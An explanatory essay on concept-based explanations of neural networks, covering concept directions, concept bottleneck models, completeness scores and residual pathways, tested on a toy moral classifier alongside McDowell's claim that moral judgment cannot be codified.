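# Completeness of Concept Vocabularies and Residual Pathways in Concept-Based Explanations, with Moral Classifiers as the Test Case

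## Concepts, bottlenecks and the claim that moral judgment cannot be codified

A concept-based explanation accounts for the output of a neural network in terms that people already use. For a program that grades knee x-rays, such an explanation might run: the joint space is narrow and there are bone spurs, so the grade is severe. The explanation draws on a fixed list of named concepts, the concept vocabulary, and that list is usually incomplete. Many methods therefore add a residual pathway, a second and unnamed route from input to output that carries whatever the names miss. (The "residual connections" of network architecture are something else.)

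Researchers developed these methods largely on photographs and medical images, but the methods apply just as well to a network that classifies acts as permissible or wrong. Some moral philosophers have long claimed that no set of statable rules, mechanically applied, yields the judgments of a morally competent person. If they are right, a list of moral concepts plus a rule for combining them must misjudge some acts. The residual pathway might correct those errors, depending on how the networks work and on what the philosophers meant.

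### Concepts as directions

A classifier takes an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, and returns one of a fixed set of labels. A neural network does this through layers of simple units, each of which produces a number, called its activation, for a given input. A layer of 500 units turns every input into a list of 500 numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in a 500-dimensional space. That point is the network's internal representation of the input at that layer. *FastCAV* (2025), a paper on finding concepts in networks with less computation, describes the network as two parts, with the layers up to the chosen one mapping the input to the point and the remaining layers mapping the point to the label.

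Single units rarely correspond to a concept people have a name for. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, instead looked for concepts as directions in a layer's activation space. To find "striped", an analyst collects pictures of striped things (around 30 sufficed in some of their experiments) and a set of random pictures, runs both sets through the network, and records each picture's position in the chosen layer's activation space. A linear classifier then finds a flat boundary between the two sets. The concept's direction is perpendicular to that boundary and points towards the striped side. An input's position along this direction roughly measures how strongly the layer responds to stripes.

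That the direction exists does not yet mean that the network uses it. To find out, Kim and colleagues asked what happens to the score for "zebra" when the point moves a tiny step along the striped direction. If **a** is the point, **v** the direction and *h* the zebra score that the later layers compute, the sensitivity is the slope

S = ∇h(**a**) · **v**.

Their summary figure is the share of zebra pictures for which S is positive. Any set of pictures, even a random one, produces a direction, so they repeated the fitting (typically 500 times) and kept only concepts whose summary figure differed reliably from one half.

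A direction gets its meaning from the examples used to compute it, which may contain more than its name suggests. When Kim and colleagues sorted pictures of stripes by a direction for "CEO", pinstripes ranked highest. Researchers have since applied the technique to language models. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) computes a direction for a word such as "Jupiter" by taking the activations at the word's position and subtracting the average for a baseline set of words.

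Kim and colleagues described an interpretation as a map from the network's space into a space of human concepts, and acknowledged that this map may fail to explain some of what the network represents. Completeness scores later quantified this gap by measuring how well the concept values alone predict the network's outputs.

### The concept bottleneck model

Reading concepts out of a finished network has a drawback. One may find a combination of units that tracks bone spurs and still not know how to change the network's verdict on bone spurs while leaving everything else alone. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, therefore built the concepts in from the start. Their model consists of two maps. The concept detector *g* takes an input *x* to *k* numbers, one for each named concept, and the label predictor *f* takes those *k* numbers to the final output:

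ŷ = f(g(x)).

The label predictor receives only the concept values, so two inputs with the same concept values must get the same label, however much they differ otherwise.

Turning an ordinary network into a concept bottleneck model takes little work. The engineer resizes one layer to *k* units and adds a training penalty when a unit's output differs from the human annotation of its concept. The engineer can train the concept detector and the label predictor separately, train the detector first and fit the predictor to its outputs, or train both together with a weight that balances concept accuracy against label accuracy.

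Koh and colleagues tested all three versions on knee x-rays, using ten clinical concepts to predict a four-level severity grade, and on bird photographs, using 112 attributes such as wing colour to tell apart 200 species. On the x-rays, the better bottleneck models had a slightly lower typical error than a standard network (0.418 grade points against 0.441). On the birds, the standard network got 17.5% of the photographs wrong, the jointly trained model 19.9%, and the other two versions about 24%.

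So the restriction hurt performance little, but both tasks suited it. Radiologists use those same ten variables to assign the severity grade, so the grade is nearly a function of the vocabulary by definition. For the birds, the researchers cleaned up noisy annotations by majority vote within each species, so every crow counted as black-winged if most crows were annotated that way. Koh and colleagues recommended the method for settings like medicine, where a standard set of concepts often defines the task, but there is no agreed set for right and wrong.

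The bottleneck makes concept intervention possible. A radiologist who sees that a supposed bone spur is an artefact of the image can overwrite the model's value for that concept and see how the grade changes. In a simulation that used the true concept values, correcting just two concepts cut the x-ray error from above 0.4 to about 0.3.

Koh and colleagues also anticipated that a concept vocabulary might be incomplete. One can then add what they called a side channel, a direct connection from the input to the label, which is the simplest form of residual pathway. They noted that after the radiologist has overwritten "bone spur", the side channel may still respond to the spur in the picture, so the intervention may not fully remove the spur's effect on the label. They suggested penalising the side channel for duplicating the named concepts, but left this to later work.

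### McDowell's thesis and its root in Aristotle

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) starts from the virtuous person, whereas moral philosophers often start by looking for principles of right conduct and then define a virtuous person as someone disposed to follow them. His example is a kind person, who can reliably tell when a situation calls for kindness and acts for that reason. He treats this sensitivity as a form of knowledge, something like a perceptual capacity. It covers more than other people's feelings. Sometimes the important fact about a proposed act is that one person has a right to it, even though it will upset another, and someone who always spared feelings would get such a case wrong.

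McDowell's uncodifiability thesis holds that what a kind person knows cannot be written down as a set of general principles. If it could, each moral judgment could be deduced from a universal premise about what to do in a certain type of situation and a particular premise that this situation is of that type. McDowell thinks it quite implausible that any reasonably adult moral outlook fits this form. However subtle and thoughtful the code, cases would turn up in which "a mechanical application of the rules would strike one as wrong". The person who drafted the code need not have changed their mind in such cases, because their view was never one that a universal formula could capture.

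McDowell credits the claim that moral judgment cannot be codified to Aristotle. In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in W. D. Ross's translation, Aristotle warns that discussions of conduct reach conclusions that are true only for the most part, and that questions of what is good for us, like questions of health, have "no fixity". People must judge what suits the occasion, as doctors and navigators do. In a later chapter, *Of equity*, he applies this idea to law. Legislators have to make general statements even on matters where no general statement can be correct, and Aristotle attributes the fault to the subject matter, not to the law or the lawgiver. He thinks such varied matters need an adaptable rule, like the strip of lead that masons on Lesbos bent to the shape of each stone.

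Aristotle agrees with this only up to a point. He also holds that adultery, theft and murder are always wrong, which looks like a short code with no exceptions. He explains that the names of such acts already imply badness. Those rules have no exceptions because people do some of the moral judging before they apply the word. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) calls Aristotle a plausible "forefather" of particularism, the family of views that deny moral principles a central role, but adds that scholars dispute this reading. It also notes that McDowell, who inspired many particularists, tends not to call himself one.

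McDowell offers little direct argument for the thesis that moral judgment cannot be codified. He says that it should be obvious to an unprejudiced eye, and spends most of his effort arguing against the prejudice that he thinks obscures it. *Can Machines Act Ethically?* (Ball, Helliwell and Rossi, 2025) explains that the opposite view is attractive because acting rationally means acting consistently, and it is hard to see how anyone could keep doing the same thing without following some general rule.

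McDowell answers with an example from Wittgenstein. Someone is told to add 2 and writes 2, 4, 6, 8 and so on up to 1000, then 1004, 1008. Everything this person did before 1000 was compatible with having understood the instruction in the ordinary way. Anybody's behaviour so far fits more than one continuation, and positing a mental mechanism that "contains" the rule adds nothing to our confidence about the next step. That confidence rests on a shared sense of what counts as similar. If even arithmetic rests on this, McDowell argues, then a moral judgment that openly appeals to it ("But don't you see?") is no worse off, and the lack of a formula does not show that the person judging is inventing the answers as they go.

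He makes a related point about teaching. A pupil sees a few cases, hears some discussion of why a particular action was the right one, and then manages new cases unaided. Supposing that the pupil has inwardly guessed a universal formula from those few cases makes this no less remarkable.

If McDowell is right about adding 2, a practice can be consistent and rational without following a rule that can be stated. The claim that moral judgment is such a practice still rests on the observation that people keep finding counterexamples to proposed codes. A philosopher can therefore accept McDowell's point about adding 2 and still expect a longer and better moral code to succeed.

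### A bottleneck as a code, and a residual as what it leaves out

A concept bottleneck model closely resembles the deduction that McDowell rejects. The concept detector supplies the particular premises, such as "this is a lie" or "this breaks a promise", the label predictor serves as the universal premise, and the label is the conclusion. The label predictor is fixed once training ends, and it labels each new case using only the detected concepts. It is often a sparse linear rule, a short list of concepts with a weight on each. These fixed weights are very nearly a general ranking of moral concerns laid down in advance of the situations life may bring, which McDowell says uncodifiability rules out.

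Engineers might train a bottleneck model on the verdicts of thoughtful people, find that it persistently gets some of them wrong, and eliminate the errors by adding a residual pathway. The pathway has no named parts, takes in the whole input, and supplies exactly what the named concepts and their rule did not. McDowell's appreciation of the particular case fits much the same description. This similarity might suggest that the engineers have found that appreciation and could now measure how large it is.

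A residual pathway, however, carries anything that helps predict the label. In an experiment designed to test robustness, Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training and shuffled the backgrounds for the test. A standard network, which has an unrestricted route from picture to label, had relied on the backgrounds and got 63% of the birds wrong, against 48% to 50% for the bottleneck models. A residual pathway also bypasses the concepts, so in a moral classifier it might come to depend on the length of a story or the tone of its narrator. It might also carry an ordinary concept that the vocabulary lacks and that could easily be added.

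An empty residual would be no easier to interpret. If the vocabulary contains "cruel", a thick concept (one that both describes and evaluates), the detector for it may be doing the kind of moral judgment the thesis is about, while the concept's name makes the vocabulary look complete. McDowell partly anticipates this in a footnote, where he remarks that any universal formula will use terms that give rise to hard cases.

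Whether moral judgment can be codified also depends on what counts as a code. A trained network is a fixed function from inputs to labels, so in a thin sense every moral classifier, including its residual, is already a rule. The same problem arises in moral philosophy. Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ morally without differing in some other respect, which seems to guarantee true universal generalisations linking moral features to other features, even if only extremely long ones. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that both sides of the debate generally agree that these do not count as moral principles, because they are massively disjunctive, contain too much irrelevant detail and explain nothing. The claim that moral judgment cannot be codified is about rules that a person could state, which excludes a few hundred million network weights.

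If a moral classifier needs a residual pathway to match competent judgment, does that pathway contain the part of the judgment that cannot be codified? And if the classifier can match that judgment without one, has someone codified it after all?

### The lying-in-a-game example

We can work through these questions with exact numbers in a small invented example. A classifier labels acts as permissible or wrong using two features. L is present when someone tells a lie, and G is present when the act is a move in a game that calls for lying, such as a bluffing card game. Each feature can be present or absent, so there are four kinds of case.

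| Case | L | G | Share of all cases | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lie, no game | absent | absent | 45% | permissible |
| Lie, no game | present | absent | 45% | wrong |
| No lie, game | absent | present | 5% | wrong |
| Lie, game | present | present | 5% | permissible |

The honest player is in the wrong because refusing to bluff spoils the game that the others agreed to play. This verdict is a stipulation of the example, as are the percentages and the classifier's perfect accuracy, though "wrong" may seem a strong word for spoiling a game.

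Half of all cases involve a lie (L), and a tenth involve a game (G). A lie counts against an act outside a game but in its favour inside one, a pattern philosophers call holism of reasons. Still, one sentence codifies the whole table: an act is permissible when L and G are both present or both absent. A person could therefore have stated whatever a residual pathway carries here.

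## How completeness scores are calculated and what they leave out

Suppose the vocabulary for the lying-in-a-game classifier contains only L, the presence of a lie. An explanation in terms of L then fits most of the classifier's verdicts and fails for every game. Completeness scores put a number on that "most". (Two other technical uses of the word have little to do with this one: an axiom in feature attribution, by which the credit given to the parts of an input must add up to the change in the output, and a metric in disentanglement research, which asks how far a single unit captures each underlying factor.)

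### From activations to a score

In *On Completeness-Aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019) start with a trained network and a set of concept directions in one of its layers. They reason that if the concepts are sufficient, the network's label for an input should be recoverable from how strongly each concept is present in it. The activation that an input x produces at the chosen layer is written φ(x), and the layers above, which turn an activation into a label, are written h. The calculation has five steps.

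1. Compute the inner product of φ(x) with each concept direction. A large value means that the input lies close to the concept. If the network handles its input in parts, such as patches of an image, do this for every part and string the results together.
2. Set values below a threshold to zero, since a low value means only that the concept is not nearby, and rescale what remains to unit length. The result is v(x), the concept scores.
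3. Train a map g that takes v(x) back to a full activation. Yeh and colleagues used a small two-layer network with 500 hidden units.
4. Feed g(v(x)) into the network's own upper layers, which stay as they were, and count how often the resulting label is right.
5. Subtract the accuracy of random guessing from this figure and from the full network's accuracy, and divide the first by the second.

As a formula, with y for the true label and a for the accuracy of random guessing:

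η = ( sup_g P[h(g(v(x))) = y] − a ) / ( P[h(φ(x)) = y] − a ).

The "sup" is the highest accuracy that any map g could reach. (Koh and colleagues used the same letter for the concept detector, which is a different function.) A score of 0 means predictions from the concepts are no more accurate than guessing, and a score of 1 means they are as accurate as the whole network's.

In the lying example, the best g for L alone leads to "wrong" for every lie and "permissible" for everything else. That is correct for the 90% of cases outside games and incorrect for the rest. A random guess between two labels is right half the time, and the classifier itself makes no mistakes, so

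η(L) = (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

With both L and G, and a g flexible enough to treat each combination separately, accuracy and the score both rise to 1. G alone scores 0, because half the acts inside games are wrong and so are half the acts outside them.

For a single yes-or-no concept and two labels, nobody needs to train g at all. Feng, Moshkovitz and colleagues (2024), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Model-Agnostic Concept Explanations*, derived a closed form. Code the concept c and the model's output h as +1 or −1, and let E[h | c] be the average output among inputs with a given concept value. The best accuracy is then

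A = ½ + ½ ( |E[h | c = +1]| · P(c = +1) + |E[h | c = −1]| · P(c = −1) ).

The formula holds because a map that takes only one binary concept as input must give one label to all inputs with the concept and one label to all inputs without it. Its accuracy is highest when it picks the more common label in each group, and the absolute values measure how far that label is ahead. If +1 stands for "wrong", the average verdict on lies is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and on other acts it is −0.8. This gives A = ½ + ½(0.4 + 0.4) = 0.90, as before. For G both averages are zero, which leaves 0.50. The same argument covers several binary concepts, with one majority label for each combination of values.

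Yeh and colleagues kept the network's own upper layers, h, instead of training a new classifier on the concept scores. They did this so that the completeness score would reflect that particular network, and because g takes less computation to train than a whole new network. But in the closed form, the upper layers matter only because they can return either label. A flexible g can learn to produce an activation that h labels correctly, even if no real input causes that activation. The completeness score therefore measures what someone could work out from the concepts, and is only weak evidence of how the network itself uses them.

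### Why nine concepts out of ten can score zero

A completeness score of 0.80 does not mean that the vocabulary contains 80% of the concepts it needs. In an extreme example from Yeh and colleagues, a model takes m features, each independently present or absent with equal probability, and outputs their exclusive-or (XOR), which is 1 when an odd number of them are present. Knowing all but one of the features gives no information about the output, so m − 1 concepts score 0, and adding the last one raises the score to 1.

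They also used the example to criticize Kim and colleagues' sensitivity measure, which considers one concept at a time and so might miss concepts that matter only in combination.

To divide the credit, Yeh and colleagues borrowed the Shapley value from game theory, where it splits the proceeds of a joint venture among the partners. Their version, ConceptSHAP, assigns concept i the share

s_i = Σ_S [ |S|! (m − |S| − 1)! / m! ] · [ η(S ∪ {i}) − η(S) ],

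where S runs over every set of concepts that leaves out i. In words: add the concepts one at a time, note how much the score rises when i arrives, and average over all possible orders. This is the only way of dividing the score that meets four conditions. The shares must add up to the full score, interchangeable concepts must get equal shares, a concept that never changes the score must get nothing, and when the score is a weighted sum of other scores, the shares must combine with the same weights.

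In the lying example, the two features can be added in two orders. If L comes first, it raises the score from 0 to 0.80 and G adds the remaining 0.20. If G comes first, it adds nothing and L adds 1. The averages are 0.90 for L and 0.10 for G. In the XOR example, every feature gets 1/m because in each order the score rises only when the last feature is added.

G's share is small only because games are rare, but a classifier without G would misclassify every game.

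### Shapes, animals and film reviews

In their experiments, Yeh and colleagues used an algorithm to search for directions with high completeness, rather than starting with named concepts. The algorithm's objective also rewards a direction for lying close to its nearest training examples and penalises it for resembling the other directions. People then look at those nearest examples and try to name each direction.

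The first test used artificial images containing up to 15 kinds of shape. Each image had 15 yes-or-no labels that depended only on the first five shapes. One label, for instance, was the XOR of the second and third. Completeness with five directions stayed above 0.93 over a range of settings. Twenty graduate students tried to identify the shape behind each direction from its ten nearest examples, with eight students judging each method. They identified all five shapes for the new algorithm, compared with an average of 3.9 for principal component analysis (which picks the directions along which activations vary most) and 3.75 for a clustering method.

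The network classified photographs of 50 kinds of animal with an accuracy of 0.9. The algorithm found 70 directions, of which 53 remained after the researchers removed near-duplicates. Completeness was above 0.9 over a range of settings. One direction, which seemed to stand for grass, ranked as important for squirrels, rabbits and bobcats, all of which appear in grassland.

The text experiment used IMDB film reviews, which a network classified as positive or negative, again with an accuracy of 0.9. Four directions, computed on ten-word stretches, had a completeness score of 0.97. Since guessing is right half the time, this corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.5 + 0.97 × 0.4 = 0.89 from the concepts alone. The ConceptSHAP shares were 0.280, 0.306, 0.174 and 0.141, which add up to 0.901 rather than the 0.97 required by the first condition on the shares. Yeh and colleagues estimated the shares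 by regression, which may explain the gap, but they do not comment on it.

They also ran a check that comes closer to showing what the network uses. They appended five phrases typical of one concept to every test review and measured the average prediction, which had been 0.516 on a scale where higher means more positive. It fell to 0.103 for the first concept and 0.364 for the second, and rose to 0.594 and 0.678 for the other two. The grass direction had no comparable test, so it is unclear whether the network depends on grass or merely encodes it.

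These experiments show that a few well-chosen directions can stand in for a whole layer. *CEBaB* (2022), a benchmark of restaurant reviews, gives better evidence on whether a list of human words can do the same. It applied the same score, with the same kind of g, to directions for four concepts that people had named in advance: ambiance, food, service and noise. These directions scored above 0.9 for every model tested. Food and service are most of what a restaurant review is about, much as the radiologists' ten variables were most of what a knee grade is about.

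### Counting information instead of correct answers

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, objected that an accuracy-based score can be perfect even when the input contains relevant information that the concepts lack. They proposed a score based on mutual information. I(y; c) is the amount, usually in bits, by which knowing the concepts c reduces uncertainty about the label y. Their completeness score divides this by the reduction one gets from knowing both the concepts and the input:

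C = I(y; c) / I(y; c, x).

C lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 exactly when the input has nothing to add once the concepts are known.

The example again uses L alone. Without any information about a case, the verdict is as uncertain as a coin toss, which is one bit. Knowing L shifts the odds to nine to one and leaves −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits of uncertainty, so L supplies 0.53 bits. A full description of the case determines the verdict and so supplies the full bit, which gives C = 0.53/1 = 0.53.

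So the same vocabulary is 80% complete by one score and 53% complete by the other. Both scores can be correct because a guess that is right nine times in ten still leaves a good deal of doubt about any particular case. How complete the vocabulary is therefore depends on the measure chosen. Neither score is the proportion of moral considerations that the vocabulary covers.

Havasi and colleagues' objection applies most clearly where people disagree. Suppose half of all acts are lies and the label on each act is the verdict of one randomly chosen judge. Half of the lies are mild, and 60% of judges call them wrong. The other half are serious, and 95% of judges call them wrong. Similarly, 60% of judges call half of the truthful acts permissible, and 95% call the other half permissible. The best guess is "wrong" for every lie and "permissible" for every truthful act, so a vocabulary containing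 only L reaches the highest possible accuracy, 77.5%. If the network is equally accurate, L has a completeness score of 1 by the formula of Yeh and colleagues. Yet L supplies only 0.23 of the 0.37 bits that the input contains about the label, so C = 0.62. The first score does not reflect the difference between a contested verdict and a settled one, which a model of moral judgment arguably ought to capture.

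Nobody can read these quantities straight off a network, so Havasi and colleagues estimated them with a model that has a residual pathway. Alongside the named concepts, the model learns a set of unnamed binary variables z, which it computes from the input. A second, small network tries to guess z from the named concepts alone. Writing H(y) for the initial uncertainty about the label, the estimate is

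The completeness score is estimated as C ≈ ( H(y) + mean log p(y) with z guessed from c ) / ( H(y) + mean log p(y) with z computed from x ), where x is the input, c the concepts, z the model's internal representation, y the class, and H(y) the entropy of y. The numerator and denominator differ only in whether z is guessed from the concepts or computed from the input.

The better the guesses perform relative to the actual values, the closer C is to 1. But if the residual pathway doesn't learn to extract something relevant from the input, the denominator will be too small and C will overstate how complete the vocabulary is.

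The researchers tested the completeness score on hospital records and on the bird photographs from the previous section. The hospital task was to compute an early warning score from 0 to 15, in which a mild fever adds one point and severe low blood pressure adds three. The 22 concepts were conditions of this kind, so the full vocabulary was complete by construction. The researchers withheld groups of concepts, and C rose towards 1 as they restored them, as it should.

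On the bird data, C reached 1 even though adding concepts still improved the accuracy of predictions from the true concepts. Havasi and colleagues explain that a photograph may not show the colour of a bird's belly, so an annotation of the belly helps to identify the species by adding information the photograph lacks. Completeness is therefore relative to the input. A moral classifier that reads a two-sentence story might have a complete vocabulary for those two sentences, even though a person would reverse the verdict after asking one more question, such as "Did he promise under threat?"

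### Matching the labels without matching the model

Yeh and colleagues describe their score as a measure of how well the concepts recover the model's prediction, but their formula measures agreement with the true labels. If y stood for the model's own output, the accuracy of the full network would always be 1 and there would be no need to divide by it. The two measures are the same for a classifier that makes no mistakes, as in the lying example, but they can differ for real networks.

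A less accurate moral classifier might get every game right but wrongly permit a group of polite lies told outside games, which make up 10% of all cases. Its accuracy would be 90%. The rule "lies are wrong, everything else is permissible" is also 90% accurate, because it gets the games wrong. The completeness score of L is therefore (0.90 − 0.50)/(0.90 − 0.50) = 1. But the rule and the classifier make different mistakes, and they disagree on 20% of cases. An auditor who relied on the score would think the explanation was complete and would not learn that the model permits these polite lies.

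Feng and colleagues avoid this by using the model's own outputs in place of the true labels. In their example of a bank's loan model, whether an applicant later repaid is irrelevant to how the applicant's profession affects the decision. With this change, L can agree with the classifier at most 80% of the time in the imagined case, which gives a score of (0.80 − 0.50)/(1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Feng and colleagues also showed that models with equal accuracy can rely on concepts differently. A logistic regression and a random forest both reached 87% accuracy on images annotated with 64 concepts, but in recognising cats, the forest put more weight on tails, torsos and legs, and the regression put more on eyes.

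In *GCExplainer*, Magister, Kazhdan and colleagues (2021) report a concept vocabulary that predicts labels more accurately than the model it is supposed to explain. They studied networks that classify graphs, such as molecules, or single nodes within a graph. Their method sorts a layer's activations into k clusters, treats each cluster as a concept, and trains a decision tree to predict the label from the clusters. The completeness score is the tree's accuracy, with no correction for guessing.

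| Dataset | Accuracy of the model | Score of the concepts | Score minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit-Binary | 0.899 | 0.967 | +0.068 |
| BA-Grid | 0.952 | 1.000 | +0.048 |
| BA-Shapes | 0.956 | 0.964 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Grid | 0.957 | 0.965 | +0.008 |
| Tree-Cycles | 0.955 | 0.949 | −0.006 |
| Mutagenicity | 0.869 | 0.713 | −0.156 |
| BA-Community | 0.990 | 0.678 | −0.312 |

On four of the seven datasets, the concepts score higher than the model. (The seven scores average 0.891, though the abstract gives 0.753.) For Reddit-Binary, where the task is to distinguish two types of online discussion, the formula of Yeh and colleagues would give (0.967 − 0.5)/(0.899 − 0.5) = 1.17. A completeness of 117% makes no sense as a measure of how much of a model someone has explained, but it is possible if the decision tree predicts the labels from the clusters better than the network's final layers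 do. Magister and colleagues took scores close to the model's accuracy as a sign that the concepts represent its reasoning well, but two predictors can be about equally accurate and still reach their predictions in different ways.

The missing correction for guessing also matters. Magister and colleagues say that the concepts describe 71.3% of the data for the molecules in the Mutagenicity dataset, but random guessing between the two classes would score 50%. The corrected score is (0.713 − 0.5)/(0.869 − 0.5) = 0.58.

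The Sidechannel Independence Score in *Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) measures how often a model's prediction stays the same when its residual pathway is switched off. Because the score compares two sets of predictions, it doesn't use the labels.

### What else changes the score

The share of games in the lying example was an assumption, and it strongly affects the results. In the following table, only the frequency of games changes. The classifier and the concepts stay the same, and lies make up half of the cases both inside and outside games.

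| Share of games | Accuracy from L alone | η(L) | C for L alone | ConceptSHAP: L / G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.92 | 0.99 / 0.01 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.53 | 0.90 / 0.10 |
| 25% | 0.75 | 0.50 | 0.19 | 0.75 / 0.25 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 / 0.50 |

In every row but the last, L gives the right verdict in all cases outside games and the wrong verdict in all cases inside them. In the last row, L is useless, so any guess is equally accurate. If games are 1% of the test cases, the vocabulary looks almost perfect. If they are half, the example becomes the two-feature version of XOR and L scores zero.

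I think the most serious problem for moral applications is that a test set drawn from everyday life will contain few unusual cases. The cases that lead philosophers to doubt moral codes are often unusual, and a vocabulary could fail on every such case and still have a completeness score of 0.98.

The score also depends on the choice of g. The definition allows any map, but this can't be taken literally with a finite set of test cases. Because a concept score is a real-valued inner product, it usually differs at least slightly between inputs, so an unrestricted g could treat a single score as a serial number and look up the right label for each case. In practice, researchers train g on one set of data and test it on another, so the published figure reflects what the chosen kind of g learned. A g that is too simple makes the vocabulary look worse than it is. Magister and colleagues chose a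 decision tree because a linear rule may not easily separate cluster labels, though whether a flexible rule still counts as an explanation is a separate question.

The completeness score also depends on the number of concepts. On BA-Shapes, Magister and colleagues got a score of 0.810 with five clusters, 0.964 with ten and 0.956 with fifteen. Adding a concept to an existing list can never lower the best attainable accuracy, but their method forms new clusters each time, so the fifteen do not contain the ten. Magister and colleagues recommend choosing the number of concepts partly by the completeness score. This is a sensible way to find good clusters, but it makes the final score partly the result of a search for high scores.

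### High scores from poor vocabularies

If a layer has 500 units and an analyst draws 500 directions at random, the directions will almost certainly be linearly independent, so their inner products with the activation determine it exactly. Leaving aside the threshold, a linear g can then reconstruct φ(x) and pass it to the upper layers, giving the random directions a score of 1. Far fewer directions may be enough if the classes are well separated, since random projections tend to preserve distances. The score of 1 follows from the algebra, but it would still be useful to report random directions as a baseline.

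Yeh and colleagues recognise that a highly complete set of concepts may not be meaningful to people. In an appendix, they prove that the principal components of a layer maximise a closely related score under conditions they call extremely stringent, and they note that such components are often hard for people to interpret. They also suggest that if a set of directions is highly complete but nobody can interpret it, the network may be basing its decisions on something that is hard to explain.

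Even a meaningful direction can encode more than the concept it is named for. Suppose the direction for "lie" gives 0.9 for lies outside games, 0.7 for lies inside games, 0.1 for truthful acts outside games, and 0.2 for truthful acts inside games. A flexible g can then separate all four kinds of case, so L alone scores 1. *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (2025) describes this problem in bottleneck models, where a predicted concept value can encode more than the probability that the concept is present. C avoids this problem when the calculation uses true yes-or-no annotations instead of the network's own estimates.

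The quickest way to get a perfect completeness score is to include the label in the vocabulary. People understand the word "wrong", and as a concept for a moral classifier it scores 1, but it explains nothing. Published work does something close to this, though less openly. In the film reviews, the words most typical of the first concept included "worst", "awful" and "waste", and those of the fourth included "excellent", "wonderful" and "perfect". The score of 0.97 is correct, but we learn little from finding that a classifier of positive and negative reviews has concepts of praise and blame.

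In the bird data, the majority vote gave all birds of a species the same values for the 112 attributes. If no two species share the same values, then the values identify the species, and the attributes are complete because of how the researchers prepared the data. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) still uses these 112 attributes as its example of a complete concept set.

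A moral vocabulary that included "unjustified" would score just as well, and as with "cruel", the moral judgment would happen in the detector for that one word.

Low scores can have more than one cause, too. Yeh, Kim and Ravikumar (2022), in *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks*, advise users who get a low score to label more concepts that might be relevant. This works immediately in the lying example, because someone can look at the misjudged cases, notice that they are all games, and add G. If the problem is a weak g or a threshold that discards useful values, new labels may not help. If nobody can say what the misjudged cases have in common, the remaining option is to let an unnamed pathway make up the difference, as Havasi and colleagues do in their model.

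## Post-hoc bottlenecks that add a residual pathway

Havasi and colleagues train their whole model and need concept annotations for the training examples. Someone who wants to explain an existing moral classifier usually lacks these annotations and may be unable to retrain the network. *Post-hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou, 2022) shows how to convert a trained network into a concept bottleneck model, and how to add a residual pathway that recovers most of the accuracy lost in the conversion.

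### From a finished network to a bottleneck

The method removes the network's final classification step and keeps the rest, the backbone *f*, fixed. The backbone turns an input *x* into a list of *d* numbers, the embedding *f*(*x*).

Each named concept needs a vector in the embedding space. This can be a direction computed from examples, as in Kim and colleagues' method. The post-hoc bottleneck computes it from 50 pairs of images with and without the concept. The images can come from a different dataset than the one the network was trained on.

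The other way to get a concept vector needs no examples. CLIP, a model trained on captioned pictures, has an image encoder and a text encoder that produce vectors in the same space, so the text encoder's output for "stripes" can serve as the vector for stripes. To choose the words, Yuksekgonul and colleagues looked up each class label in ConceptNet, a public database of everyday facts. For a cat, it lists whiskers, four legs and sharp claws.

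The value of concept *i* is then the embedding's coordinate along the concept's vector **c**ᵢ:

f_C⁽ⁱ⁾(x) = ⟨f(x), **c**ᵢ⟩ / ‖**c**ᵢ‖².

A linear label predictor *g* puts a weight on each of these values. Yuksekgonul and colleagues fit it by solving

min_g E[ L(g(f_C(x)), y) ] + (λ / (N_c K)) · Ω(g), with Ω(g) = α‖**w**‖₁ + (1 − α)‖**w**‖₂².

Here L is the classification loss, y the true label, N_c the number of concepts, K the number of labels, **w** the weights, and λ the strength of the penalty Ω. With α set to 0.99, nearly all of the penalty falls on the absolute size of the weights. This pushes many of them to exactly zero and leaves a short list of concepts for each label. For photographs of skin lesions, the concepts with the largest weights towards "malignant" were blue-whitish veils, atypical pigment networks and irregular streaks, which is consistent with medical knowledge.

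If this bottleneck is less accurate than the original network, they freeze both the concept vectors and *g*, and fit a residual predictor *r*:

min_r E[ L( g(f_C(x)) + r(f(x)), y ) ], with r(f(x)) = **w**_r · f(x) + b_r.

The resulting model, called a hybrid, predicts by adding the bottleneck's score *g* and the residual's score *r*. Because *g* stays frozen in the last step, deleting *r* afterwards restores the bottleneck's predictions exactly.

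### The residual predictor receives the whole embedding

The pathway *r* is residual only in the sense that it is fitted last. Its input is all of *f*(*x*), including the directions that belong to named concepts, which are not subtracted first. If the sparsity penalty has set a useful concept's weight to zero, *r* can restore it, and *r* can also cancel a weight that *g* has assigned.

In the lying-in-a-game example, suppose the vocabulary contains only L (lying), and the bottleneck scores every lie +1 and every truthful act −1, where a positive total means "wrong". Both residuals in the following table correct the verdict on every lie told in a game.

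| Case | Bottleneck | Residual A | Total with A | Residual B | Total with B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No lie, no game | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −3 |
| Lie, no game | +1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | +3 |
| No lie, game | −1 | +2 | +1 | +2 | +1 |
| Lie, game | +1 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −1 |

Residual A is a residual in the ordinary sense, because it is zero wherever the bottleneck is already right. Residual B contains the full verdict on every case, so it would classify perfectly without the bottleneck. A linear *r* can produce either one. Suppose ℓ is the lie score and v is the classifier's own verdict, each coded +1 or −1 and each computable from the embedding by a linear formula. Then A is v − ℓ and B is 2v.

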